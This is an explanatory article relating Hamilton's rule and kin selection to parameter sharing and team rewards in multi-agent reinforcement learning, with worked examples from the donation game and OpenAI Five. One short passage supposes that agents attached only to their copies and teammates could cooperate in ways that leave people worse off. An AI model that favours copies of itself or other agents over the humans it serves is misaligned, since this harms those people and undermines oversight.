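# Shared weights and team rewards as an analogue of genetic relatedness in multi-agent reinforcement learning

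## Kin selection and how agents are trained together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in one environment, like teammates in a video game or robots in a warehouse. An agent is a system that observes, acts and learns to achieve something, and each running instance counts as one agent. Engineers who train a group of agents often run all of them on the same neural network, reward each of them for the group's result, or do both. Animals often reduce their own chances of surviving or reproducing to help relatives, because relatives carry copies of the same genes, and agents that share a network or a reward look like the closest relatives. How good the comparison is depends on how kinship affects evolution and on how sharing a network and sharing a reward each affect what a network learns.

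### Altruism and Hamilton's rule

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's own expected number of offspring and raises another organism's. The definition does not depend on intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, so it applies even to insects. A sterile worker ant leaves no offspring and spends its life caring for the queen's. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns others but draws the predator's attention to itself. Natural selection ought to remove such behaviour, because monkeys that keep quiet get the warnings without the risk and leave more young.

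William Hamilton worked out the standard explanation of how altruism evolves in the early 1960s. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, imagined a gene G that makes its bearers help others. Whether G spreads depends on how the help affects all copies of G, including those in other individuals. G spreads if the help adds genes to the next generation among which G is more common than in the population as a whole, and helping relatives can do this. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, developed the argument into a full mathematical model and introduced inclusive fitness. An organism's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction, excluding any part due to its neighbours, plus its effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness.

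The condition that came out of this work, Hamilton's rule, fits on one line. Selection favours a helping trait when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them. The usual way to find r is from the family tree, as the probability that two individuals carry, at a given place in the genome, copies of one gene from a common ancestor. In species with two parents, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. For clones it is 1. Hamilton's own illustration was that a gene for helping brothers and sisters spreads only if they gain more than twice what the helper loses.

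The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly announced in the 1950s that he would lay down his life for "eight cousins or two brothers". Birch, in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, finds no conclusive proof that he did, but quotes a 1955 article in which Haldane reasoned along the same lines. Suppose a rare gene makes its bearer jump into a river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is the bearer's own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene, so five copies are saved for each one lost. Haldane added that the two times he had pulled people out of the water, he had no time for such calculations. Helpers don't need to make them, because the rule describes which traits spread, whatever the helper is thinking.

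### The donation game

The donation game is the simplest setting in which to work the rule through. Each of two players chooses whether to help. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to one player are:

| | The other helps | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Does not help** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing to help leaves a player better off by 1, whatever the other player does, but two players who both refuse get nothing, when each could have had 2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* contains a proof that no other symmetric game with two players and two choices can have this structure, in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner chooses. *Simple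 evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) treats the game as the benchmark for studying how cooperation evolves and points out that average payoffs translate directly into rates of cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, an average payoff of 1.5 per player means that players help 75% of the time.

Now suppose that payoffs represent offspring, and that offspring inherit their parent's type, helper or non-helper. If a share p of a large population helps and players meet at random, a helper earns 3p − 1 on average and a non-helper earns 3p. Helpers earn 1 less at every value of p, so selection eliminates them.

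When players are paired with relatives instead, a player's partner has the same type by descent with probability r and is otherwise in effect a random draw. A helper then earns 3[r + (1 − r)p] − 1, because relatives of helpers tend to be helpers, and a non-helper earns 3(1 − r)p. The difference is 3r − 1 whatever the value of p, which is Hamilton's rb − c with b = 3 and c = 1. Helping therefore spreads when r is above 1/3. It gives a net gain of 0.5 between siblings (r = 1/2) and 2 between clones (r = 1), but a net loss of 0.625 between cousins (r = 1/8).

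### Relatedness as a statistic

That calculation used a family tree only in its first step. The result came from a correlation in which helpers met helpers more often than non-helpers did. Hamilton recognised this in the 1970s and replaced his coefficient of relationship with a more general measure of how likely altruist and recipient are to share genes, whether through kinship or not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) lists several possible causes of the correlation, including kin recognition, offspring settling near their birthplace, and a preference for the same habitat.

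So the modern meaning of relatedness is comparative. It measures how much likelier than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry the actor's genes. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give a common formula:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that actor and recipient carry identical copies of the gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. In a very large population, Q̄ is close to zero and the formula gives the family-tree value. When Q̄ is larger, the result can differ considerably from that value. For a pair with Q = 0.5, relatedness falls to about 0.17 if Q̄ is 0.4, and helping is no longer worthwhile in the donation game. If Q̄ is 0.5, relatedness is zero.

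Relatedness can be negative. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that when N players meet at random in the donation game, helpers trail non-helpers by c + b/(N − 1), where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. The second term arises because players can't meet themselves, so a helper has one fewer helper among its possible partners than a non-helper does. In Hamilton's rule, this corresponds to a relatedness r of −1/(N − 1). In a group of four with b = 3 and c = 1, helpers trail by 2, compared with 1 from the cost alone.

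Selection for helping also depends on whom the recipient then competes with. If the recipient's extra offspring crowd out neighbours who are just as closely related to the helper, the family gains nothing. In one of Krupp and Maciejewski's examples, everyone nearby is close kin (Q = 0.8), and selection favours no sacrifice, however small.

Relatedness is undefined when every member of the population is identical, because Q and Q̄ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. With no rival gene in the population, the helping gene cannot become more common. Biologists seldom face this case, but in machine learning it is common for every agent in a training run to have the same network.

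Biologists and philosophers still argue about what Hamilton's rule explains. Birch concedes to critics that its most general form is close to a tautology, because anyone with the data to compute r, b and c exactly can already compute the evolutionary change directly. He defends it as a way of sorting explanations, since a costly trait that spreads by selection must do so because of some source of relatedness. More specific versions make predictions but require stronger assumptions. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the original rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve among robots, although their artificial genes violated several of its usual assumptions.

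### How agents learn, alone and together

Evolution changes how common each gene is in a population, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number computed by a rule the designers wrote. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, such as one game. Training adjusts the agent's weights, the learned numbers in its neural network that determine how it behaves.

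A policy gradient method, one of the two main families that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes, makes the adjustment roughly like this:

change in weights = step size × return × (the direction that makes the chosen action likelier)

After a high return, the method adjusts the weights to make the actions the agent just took more likely. A low positive return leads to a smaller adjustment in the same direction, and a negative return makes those actions less likely. Practical versions apply the same principle but compare the return with an average. Over many episodes, the agent comes to favour actions that tend to precede high returns.

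Designers who add a second agent have to decide what counts as its return and whose weights the update changes. Cooperative Pong, one of the test games in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020), is a good small example. Two agents control paddles of different shapes and try to keep a ball in play for as long as possible. Suppose each step with the ball in play is worth one point.

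Under a team reward, both agents receive every point. If the ball stays in play for 200 steps, each agent's return is 200, even if one of them made all the difficult saves. Under parameter sharing, one set of weights controls both paddles. Each agent still has its own observations and actions, but the experience of both updates the same weights.

Agents with the same weights can behave differently. Designers can add a label to each agent's observation to identify the agent, and the network can learn to respond to the label. Terry and colleagues proved that a single network with such labels can represent the best policy for every agent, even when the agents have different jobs. In one of their games, knights and archers fight zombies together, and one network can control both, much as liver cells and nerve cells share one genome.

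Team reward and parameter sharing often come together, but either can occur without the other:

| | Everyone gets the team reward | Rewards differ |
|---|---|---|
| **One set of weights** | Cooperative Pong with one network for both paddles | Ordinary Pong, in which a network plays against itself |
| **Separate weights** | One robot whose front and hind legs have their own networks | Two learners in the donation game, each rewarded with its own payoff |

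The top right-hand cell covers agents with identical weights and opposed interests. Terry and colleagues note that parameter sharing in a competitive game is the same as simple self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

In this section, a copy of an agent is another running instance of the same weights. A teammate is an agent whose results count toward the same training reward, whether or not it is a copy. A peer is any other AI agent that an agent meets while working, and it may be a copy, a teammate, both or neither.

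### Why engineers share weights and rewards

Parameter sharing did not originate in ideas about kinship. Terry and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan, and its use with deep neural networks to two papers from 2017. One of these, Chu and Ye's *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the practical problem that a leading method of the time did not scale well as the number of agents grew. Their shared networks learned faster, used less memory and worked better with larger groups.

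If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts three steps, Amato's formula gives each agent 128 possible plans, where a plan specifies an action for everything the agent might have observed so far. The pair has 128 × 128, or 16,384, joint plans. With a fourth step, the pair has more than a billion, but only 32,768 if both agents must follow the same plan, with no labels to tell them apart. Practical methods are more efficient than searching through every plan, but this reduction helps explain why sharing is appealing.

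Sharing one network among all agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) compared one fully shared network with separate networks on several standard tasks. The shared network did better in a foraging game and in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where the best team strategy has all agents do much the same thing, such as firing at the nearest enemy, and where one network learns from every agent's experience. The separate networks did better on simulated robots whose front and hind legs were separate agents. Much current work, including *Prism*, seeks a compromise in which agents share most of the network and differ in a small part of it.

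Agents in a cooperative task are given a team reward because they all have the same goal, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) derives the joint reward from this shared goal. Designers who want the paddles to keep the ball in play reward them all when it stays in play. Rewarding each paddle separately for its saves would require someone to decide in advance how much each save was worth, and it might teach the paddles to compete for the ball.

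### The analogy and what it leaves open

The analogy is strongest when two agents are copies of each other. They match at every weight, as clones match at every gene, so r = 1, the highest value that a family tree allows. Hamilton's rule then reduces to b > c, which favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. A team reward leads to the same condition, because training rewards the team's total. In the donation game, one act of help takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to its teammate, which raises that total by 2. In nature, the cells of an animal's body are close to clones, and nearly all of them give up reproduction in favour of the few that become eggs or sperm. Krupp and Maciejewski count that division of labour among the severe sacrifices that evolutionary theory has to explain.

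In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave learning agents artificial genes, weighted their rewards by relatedness, and recovered Hamilton's rule. In their view, agents in ordinary teams cooperate fully with teammates and compete with everyone else, whereas kinship allows every degree of cooperation in between.

Natural selection favours behaviour according to its effect on copies of genes, whereas a training update follows whatever reward the designers chose. Two copies of an agent playing Pong against each other get no reward for the weights they share. The choice of reward also affects whether the word "altruism" fits, because biologists require an altruist to lose something. Behaviour that benefits both parties is easier to explain and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, needs no relatedness. An agent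 that gives up one point so that its teammate gains three makes a sacrifice in game points but gains in the team reward it is trained on.

Helping that reduces an animal's own reproduction evolves only where the help tends to reach other carriers of the gene for it. Because help can also reach animals without the gene, selection can favor animals that discriminate. An agent trained only with copies of itself or teammates has had no chance to learn to distinguish them from other agents. It might help any agent that takes a teammate's place, or it might fail to help any agent that behaves differently from its training partners.

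Humans share none of an agent's weights, and outcomes for humans affect its reward only if designers include them. If the kinship analogy is taken literally, r between an agent and a human is zero, so no benefit to the human, however large, outweighs a cost to the agent. Likewise, virtually all the genuine cases of biological altruism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises are between members of the same species.

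The comparison with genetic relatedness matters to the dispute over whether AI systems could become kind. If training for teamwork produces a general readiness to help, people might benefit from it, as strangers benefit from human sympathies that first evolved among kin. But if agents become attached only to their copies and teammates, better cooperation among them could leave people worse off.

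## Team reward as a degree of relatedness

Designers can make an agent's reward depend on other agents' results as much or as little as they like. Suppose a learner in the donation game receives its own payoff plus r times the other player's. With a benefit b of 3, a cost c of 1 and r = 1/2, its rewards are:

| | The other helps | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Does not help** | 2.5 | 0 |

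Helping now earns 0.5 more than refusing, whatever the other player does. It takes c from the learner's own payoff and adds b to the other player's. The reward weights the other player's payoff by r, so helping changes the reward by rb − c. Helping increases the reward when rb is greater than c, which is the condition in Hamilton's rule.

In evolution, the rule works only because helpers among relatives tend to meet other helpers. But a learner with this reward does better by helping even a partner that never helps anyone, as the right-hand column shows. The partner matters only through how much its payoff counts in the reward. The effective relatedness between the two agents is the weight on the partner's payoff divided by the weight on the learner's own. Designers choose this value and can change it during training. They can also make it one-sided, so that one agent is rewarded for the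 other's success but not the reverse.

### Artificial genes

Rosseau and colleagues based this weight on artificial genes. Each agent has a genotype, a row of genes that each come in several variants. The weight on another agent's payoff is the Hamming similarity, the share of positions at which the two genotypes match. For example, genotypes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each agent receives its own payoff plus 3/4 of the other's.

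The main experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible genotype with six genes and two variants of each. They were Q-learners, which keep a table of the estimated reward for each action and usually take the action with the higher estimate. The table had separate estimates for each opponent, so an agent could learn to help some and refuse others. Agents could not see any genotypes and kept no record of past moves. At every step, each agent played everyone, including itself, with c fixed at 1 and b varying between runs.

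The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the rest. They did so whether they started out as cooperators, defectors or a mixture. When they received only their own payoffs, they all defected.

The match with Hamilton's rule is expected, because the reward is set up so that helping increases an agent's reward exactly when similarity times b exceeds c. The experiment shows that simple learners can work out whether to help each of 64 partners separately, with no information about genes except the rewards they receive. The genes only set the reward, and no agent in the experiment inherits anything or dies, so the result is not evidence that kinship effects arise in learning on their own.

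Hamming similarity also differs from biological relatedness, which compares the recipient with a random member of the population. Two genotypes drawn at random from the 64 match at half their positions on average, so the biologists' formula gives a pair with a similarity of 1/2 a relatedness of zero, and a pair with 5/6 a relatedness of 2/3. With b = 3 and c = 1, the reward favours helping any agent that matches at three or more positions. This includes 42 of the 64 genotypes, but 20 of those are no more similar than average, and natural selection would not favour helping them. A reward can make all the agents in a population kin even when they are identical and biological relatedness is undefined.

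In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. Each of the eight genotypes had eight agents, which formed a community. Agents had nine links each on average, and links were more likely within communities than between them, as they are among animals that settle near their birthplace. Cooperation was more common when b was large relative to c and when few links connected different communities.

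The similarity measure explains why links between communities matter. An agent that must act the same way towards all its neighbours gains by cooperating if their average similarity to it exceeds c/b. If a link between communities is a tenth as likely as one within them, that average is about 0.75, so cooperating is worthwhile once b exceeds about 1.3 times c. If all links are equally likely, the average is 0.49 and b must be about twice c. Some cooperation also appeared in these networks when agents received only their own payoffs. Refusing to cooperate always earns more under that reward, so this cooperation must come from the way the agents learned.

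### Learning to die for the family

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) weighted rewards by shared genes in a grid world where agents gathered food, attacked each other and reproduced. At every step, a living agent's reward was the sum of its genetic similarity to all living agents, itself included, so an agent with nine living clones received 10. When an agent died, it received a final reward for its relatives alive at each step after its death, with later steps counting for less.

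In the simpler version of this world, five founders each had a different single gene, and their offspring were exact copies. Training went through four stages. Agents first learned to survive, and attacked everyone they met. Then they learned to reproduce, which brought them into contact with more relatives, and violence within families peaked. Next they began to spare their kin, which they could recognise because they observed each neighbour's kinship to them. Finally, old and infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on half of their stored food. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family, that family ended up smaller.

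A harder version had two parents per child and 32 genes, which allows 33 levels of kinship. Training produced larger populations there too, but Rosseau and colleagues doubt that it clearly demonstrated social relations that teams cannot have. In their example of what such relations might look like, A shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, B and C share only 20%, and food is so scarce that helping is worthwhile only between agents that share more than 50%. A is then on good terms with both, while B and C are enemies. Ordinary teams do not allow this, because two agents on A's team are also on each other's.

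### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, had an effective relatedness that its designers adjusted during training. Two teams of five heroes fight in Dota 2, and five copies of one network controlled the five heroes on OpenAI's side. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, each hero earned individual rewards for things such as gold and experience and lost reward for dying. A setting called team spirit, written here as t, controlled how much of this the team shared:

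reward = (1 − t) × own individual reward + t × team average

An agent's own reward enters this formula twice, once directly with weight 1 − t and once as part of the average. In a team of n agents, its share of the average has weight t/n. A teammate's reward enters only through the average, with weight t/n. Dividing the teammate's weight by the agent's total weight on itself gives:

effective relatedness = t / (n − t(n − 1))

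A team spirit of 0.5 sounds like the relatedness of siblings, but with five agents it comes to only 1/6:

| Team spirit | Effective relatedness among five agents | Helping pays when b/c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger teams reduce effective relatedness further. At a team spirit of 0.5, it is 1/(n + 1) for a team of n, which is 1/3 in a pair and 1/21 in a team of twenty. Effective relatedness is the same for every team size only when team spirit is 0 or 1.

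OpenAI raised team spirit during training. In the main run it went from 0.3 to 1, which raised effective relatedness from 0.08, less than that of first cousins, to that of clones. For earlier versions, OpenAI (2018) described a rise from 0 to 1 when it announced the system, and the developer dfarhi, in *Dota Reward Function*, gave 0.2 to 0.97. Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent from scratch and began raising team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13. They had planned to go on to 1, but the new agent matched the original's skill before then, so its heroes' effective relatedness ended a little below that of full siblings.

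The reward for gold illustrates the effect of the change. Each unit of gold was worth 0.006, so a hero that gave up 100 gold to let a teammate gain 300 lost 0.6 of individual reward, and the teammate gained 1.8. This trade lowered the first hero's final reward by about 0.35 at a team spirit of 0.3 and raised it by about 0.07 at 0.8. The hero would break even at a team spirit of 0.71, where effective relatedness is 1/3.

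The formula covers only individual rewards. Winning the game or destroying an enemy tower earned all five heroes the same reward at any level of team spirit, so they shared an interest in winning even when team spirit was zero.

The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. dfarhi explains that this kept the two teams from finding ways to gain together. The subtraction also makes effective relatedness between enemies negative, and at full team spirit it is −1. In 80% of training games, the latest version of the network played both sides. Each hero in those games had the same weights as the other nine, but an effective relatedness of 1 to its four teammates and −1 to its five opponents.

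### Altruism or common interest

The Dota commentator Blitz said that playing with such teamwork, the bots felt like "five selfless players", a remark that OpenAI quoted in its announcement. Whether a helpful agent makes a sacrifice depends on what one counts. Suppose an agent gives up 1 so that its teammate gains 3, and a full team reward pays each of them the team's total:

| | Helper | Teammate |
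|---|---|---|
| **Change in individual score** | −1 | +3 |
| **Change in training return** | +2 | +2 |

No agent gives up any of its training return, although the individual scores look like altruism. Apart from errors, training cannot favour actions that lower the expected return of the agent taking them.

Biologists call helping kin altruism even though it raises the helper's inclusive fitness. But an animal's own offspring can be counted without calculating inclusive fitness, and a sterile worker ant has none. An agent's individual score affects its training only to the extent that the reward includes it. In Cooperative Pong, both paddles receive every point, so neither has an individual score to give up. Rosseau and colleagues treat the individual payoff as an agent's personal fitness, which lets them say that an agent sacrifices fitness, but an agent with a low payoff in their games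 does not die or leave fewer copies.

The word fits better in the grid world of Abrantes and colleagues, where agents die and reproduce. Even there, the agents that let relatives eat them were infertile, so they gave up no future offspring. They gave up their remaining steps of life, and the final reward for surviving relatives could more than make up for that.

A full team reward is better described as common interest. The distinction matters in practice because agents with an effective relatedness r below 1 still have conflicts. At r = 1/2 and c = 1, an agent refuses to give help worth 1.5 to its teammate, although the pair would gain 0.5. The two disagree about any help worth more than c but less than c/r, a range that disappears at r = 1. An agent trained only under a full team reward therefore learns to help the team but never learns to accept a lower return for another agent's benefit.

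### Clones and suppressed competition

Evolutionary biologists face a similar question when they ask whether an insect colony has a single interest. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), asked when natural selection shapes a group as if the group were trying to maximise its own reproduction. They used a standard result that splits selection into two parts:

change in gene frequency = selection between groups + selection within groups

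Selection within groups favours members that reproduce more than their neighbours, sometimes at the group's expense. Gardner and Grafen found that selection shapes the group as a unit only if there is no selection within the group. This happens when the members are clones, because there are no genetic differences among them to select. It also happens when competition is suppressed so completely that all members can expect the same reproductive success. Honeybees come close to this, because workers stop one another from reproducing. If members differ genetically and can compete, even strong selection between groups does not shape the group as a unit.

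Agents with shared weights correspond to clones. A full team reward corresponds to suppressed competition, because all members get the same return regardless of what each did or how different their networks are. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) ranks such suppression alongside kin selection as the second major force behind cooperation. Individuals that cannot compete with their neighbours can do better only by making the group more productive, and the same is true of agents with a team reward. So although a full team reward leads to the same rule for helping as kinship between clones, it works more like the policing in a beehive. One difference is that bees had to evolve their policing, whereas designers impose a team reward. Gardner and Grafen regard the bees' policing as a cause of group adaptation, not a product of it.

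By this standard, a Dota team with a team spirit of 0.8 is not a single unit because, although its heroes compete as a team, one hero can still raise its own reward by lowering a teammate's.

Gardner and Grafen tested six links between natural selection and what would be best for the group. All six hold for clones, but only four hold when competition within the group is suppressed, because the group can get stuck in a worse arrangement. For example, two agents might each choose left or right, with the team scoring 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. If both choose left, neither can improve the score by changing alone. In a group of clones, a new variant changes everyone's choice, so selection can favor the switch to right.

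In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) suggest that suppression may pass all six tests if new variants can arrive as complete groups, for instance by migration. Designers can similarly try out a whole new team at once. But policy gradient training changes weights in small steps, so even agents that share a network can get stuck choosing left. If the network chooses right less than a third of the time, slightly raising that probability loses more reward from mismatches than it gains from matches.

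Twyman and Gardner also show why kinship still matters in a colony where only the queen breeds. Selection can improve the workers' genes that influence the colony's behavior only if the queen carries copies of them to pass on. Her relatedness to the workers can therefore be very low, but not zero. In training, by contrast, each update directly changes the weights of the agents involved, so a team reward can produce cooperation between agents that share no weights.

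### Lazy agents and the credit for success

A full team reward removes conflicts of interest but makes it harder for agents to learn which of their actions helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. A team reward includes the effects of every agent's actions, whereas Hamilton's inclusive fitness leaves out the effects of neighbours' actions on an individual. If one paddle in Cooperative Pong makes every save while the other wanders, a high return reinforces the wandering as well as the saves. Such errors tend to cancel out over many games, but learning is slow.

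As a rough model of this noise, suppose the individual rewards of five agents vary independently and by the same amount, and each agent's actions affect only its own reward. If the agents share everything, the team's total has five times the variance of one agent's reward, but the effect of any one action is no bigger, so an agent needs about five times as many episodes to find out whether an action helped. With partial sharing, the variance is 1 + 4r² times as large, where r is the effective relatedness. Teammates add only about 2% to the variance at a team spirit of 0.3, but 79% at 0.8 and 400% at 1.

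This was the reason for OpenAI's schedule. Berner and colleagues found that a team spirit of zero worked best at the very start of training, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected 1 to be best later, because it matches the real goal, but their comparison covered only early training. They had also briefly tried drawing a random team spirit for each game and showing it to the agents, to get both selfish and selfless games, but they dropped the idea because it did not seem to help.

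Sharing more of the reward may sometimes reduce noise. Divine Rapier, a valuable item in Dota, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and either side can pick it up. When OpenAI retrained its agent from scratch, the agent got worse after it began using the item. The original agent had access to the item only after team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that at lower settings, individual rewards became erratic when such a valuable item changed hands.

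Poor credit assignment can also produce "lazy agents", which contribute little while their teammates do the work. Suppose one agent already plays well and a second is still a beginner. With practice, the beginner could add 3 points to the team's score, but for now its attempts to help get in the way and lower the score by 1 point on average. Training then teaches it to keep still, so it never gets that practice.

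Laziness of this kind looks like free riding, in which an individual benefits from work it leaves to others, but agents under a full team reward have no incentive to free ride because the team's loss is also theirs. They do have an incentive when they share gains but bear their own losses. If a job earns 3 points for a team of five that splits the gain equally, an agent that loses 1 point by doing the job gets back only 0.6. Better credit assignment can correct laziness in agents that are still learning, but it would only make a free rider more certain that doing the job lowers its own reward.

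One remedy for the credit problem is value decomposition, which Abrantes and colleagues took from a 2017 method called Value Decomposition Networks. The method assumes that the value of a team's combined actions is a sum of separate parts:

team value ≈ value of agent 1's action + value of agent 2's action + …

Each part depends only on what that agent observes and does. During training, the method compares the sum with the team's actual results and adjusts all the parts to reduce the error. Suppose the team scores 2 when agent 1 helps and agent 2 is idle, 0 when both are idle, and 4 when both help. If idling counts as zero, the only parts that fit are 2 for each agent's help. An idle agent still receives the team reward, but its idling earns no credit. After training, every agent can choose the action with the highest value in its own part, without consulting the others.

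Value decomposition leaves effective relatedness unchanged, because the agents still learn to maximise the team's return. Abrantes and colleagues adapted it to families by weighting each relative's contribution by kinship, and by averaging the contributions instead of summing them because families grow and shrink. When an agent died, they estimated its final reward from its surviving relatives' values, so they did not have to keep running the simulation to see how the family fared.

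The assumption that values add up fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. In the game of left and right, the two matching choices score 1 and 2, and the two mismatches score 0. The agents' values for both matches should therefore add up to 3, and their values for both mismatches should add up to 0. But both sums contain the same four values, one for each agent's left and one for each agent's right, so no choice of values can satisfy both. Later methods such as QMIX and QTRAN combine the values in other ways, which lets them represent some of the teamwork that a plain sum cannot.

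## What shared weights do when rewards are separate

A full team reward teaches agents to cooperate whether or not they share weights. If the kinship analogy holds and copies are kin in the way that clones are, agents that share all their weights should learn to help each other whenever b is greater than c, even if each receives only its own payoff.

One round of the donation game between two copies, with b = 3 and c = 1, is enough to test this. Because the copies have the same weights, they help with the same probability p, but each draws its action independently, so one may help while the other refuses. Whether training raises or lowers p depends on how the training method tests changes.

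### Credit for single actions

A policy gradient method multiplies the return that followed an action by the direction that makes the action likelier. When p is the only thing to learn, that direction is 1/p after helping and −1/(1 − p) after refusing. (Rarer actions get larger steps, which makes up for their rarity.) Suppose training credits each action only with the return of the agent that took it. The gradient, meaning the average push on p from one agent's experience, then has two parts:

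- The agent helps with probability p. It pays c, and its partner helps it with probability p, so its average return is pb − c. This part comes to p × (1/p) × (pb − c) = pb − c.
- The agent refuses with probability 1 − p, and its average return is pb. This part comes to (1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × pb = −pb.

The total is −c, or −1 in the example. The partner's help cancels out because the agent receives it just as often when refusing as when helping. Both copies' updates lower the shared probability p until neither copy helps. In a real network, p depends on many weights, which changes the size of each step but not its direction.

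Training keeps reinforcing the action that earned an agent more, even though this leaves both agents with less. At p = 0.5, each copy's expected return is 1. An update that lowers p to 0.4 reduces both expected returns to 0.8.

A change in shared weights changes both agents' behaviour, but the update includes only one of the two effects on each agent's return. As p rises, an agent loses c through its own extra help and gains b through its partner's. The update pairs each agent's return with that agent's own actions, so it includes only the −c. To include the b, it would also have to pair each agent's return with its partner's actions.

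### Changes to the weights as a whole

Evolution strategies, an alternative to policy gradients, pick up both. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that adds small random changes to all the weights, plays a whole episode with the changed weights, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Policy gradient methods put the random variation in the actions instead. Salimans and colleagues trained single agents to play Atari games and control simulated walking robots. The natural extension to two copies is to let both play with the same changed weights and to score the changes by the copies' average return.

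Suppose a change to the weights moves p to p + e for both copies, where e is zero on average and has variance v. The method estimates the gradient as the average of score × e, divided by v:

1. The average return of the two copies is (b − c)(p + e).
2. Multiplying by e gives (b − c)pe + (b − c)e².
3. Over many random changes, the first term averages zero and the second averages (b − c)v.
4. Dividing by v leaves b − c.

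In the example this is +2, so p rises until both copies always help. Around p = 0.5, increasing p from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the average return from 0.8 to 1.2, and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

The gradient is still b − c even if the method scores only one copy's own return, because the partner carries the same change, as in textbook kin selection.

Both cases fit one formula. Let ρ be the correlation between the random variation in one agent's behaviour and the random variation in its partner's. When training credits each agent with its own return, the gradient on helping is

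ρb − c

which is Hamilton's rule with ρ in place of r. Evolution strategies change both copies together, so ρ is 1. A policy gradient method varies single actions, which the copies draw separately, so ρ is 0. Identical twins who each learn from their own experience are in much the same position, since their matching genes do nothing to make one twin's good fortune reinforce the other's generosity. If engineers gave both copies the same random draws in the same situations, the copies' actions would always match, and even a policy gradient method with separate returns would teach them to help. (Language models might also match each other's choices by reasoning about them.)

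### Methods in common use

Most multi-agent methods assign credit to individual actions, so it matters whose return determines that credit. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple version in which the credit comes from each agent's own reward. Independent PPO, a popular method that assigns credit the same way, can use one network for all agents, and the gradient on helping is then −c.

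MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) also usually runs on one network, but with a team reward. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) write MAPPO's objective with a single advantage, the amount by which a result beats expectations, for the whole team. This one number determines the credit for every agent's action, and an act of help raises it by b − c. Value decomposition also favours helping, because it learns from the team's return.

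| Training method | Weights | Gradient on helping | Effective relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, own returns | Shared or separate | −1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, team total | Shared or separate | +2 | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, both copies changed together | Shared | +2 | 1 |

Experiments with richer games support the same conclusion. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of games in which individual and group interests conflict. In one of them, Clean Up, players earn rewards by eating apples, but apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river. The researchers trained agents using independent PPO with one shared network. The agents learned to defect when rewarded individually and to cooperate when given a common reward, although the agents in each condition were copies of one another.

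In repeated games, an agent can earn more by helping a partner that responds in kind, but learning agents often fail to discover this. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes policy gradient agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in self-play. They could observe both players' last moves, which is enough to play tit for tat by copying the partner's last move. Yet they reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did, so the game was no longer a dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent training consistently drove several model families towards greedy play. Models trained with a method called Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors.

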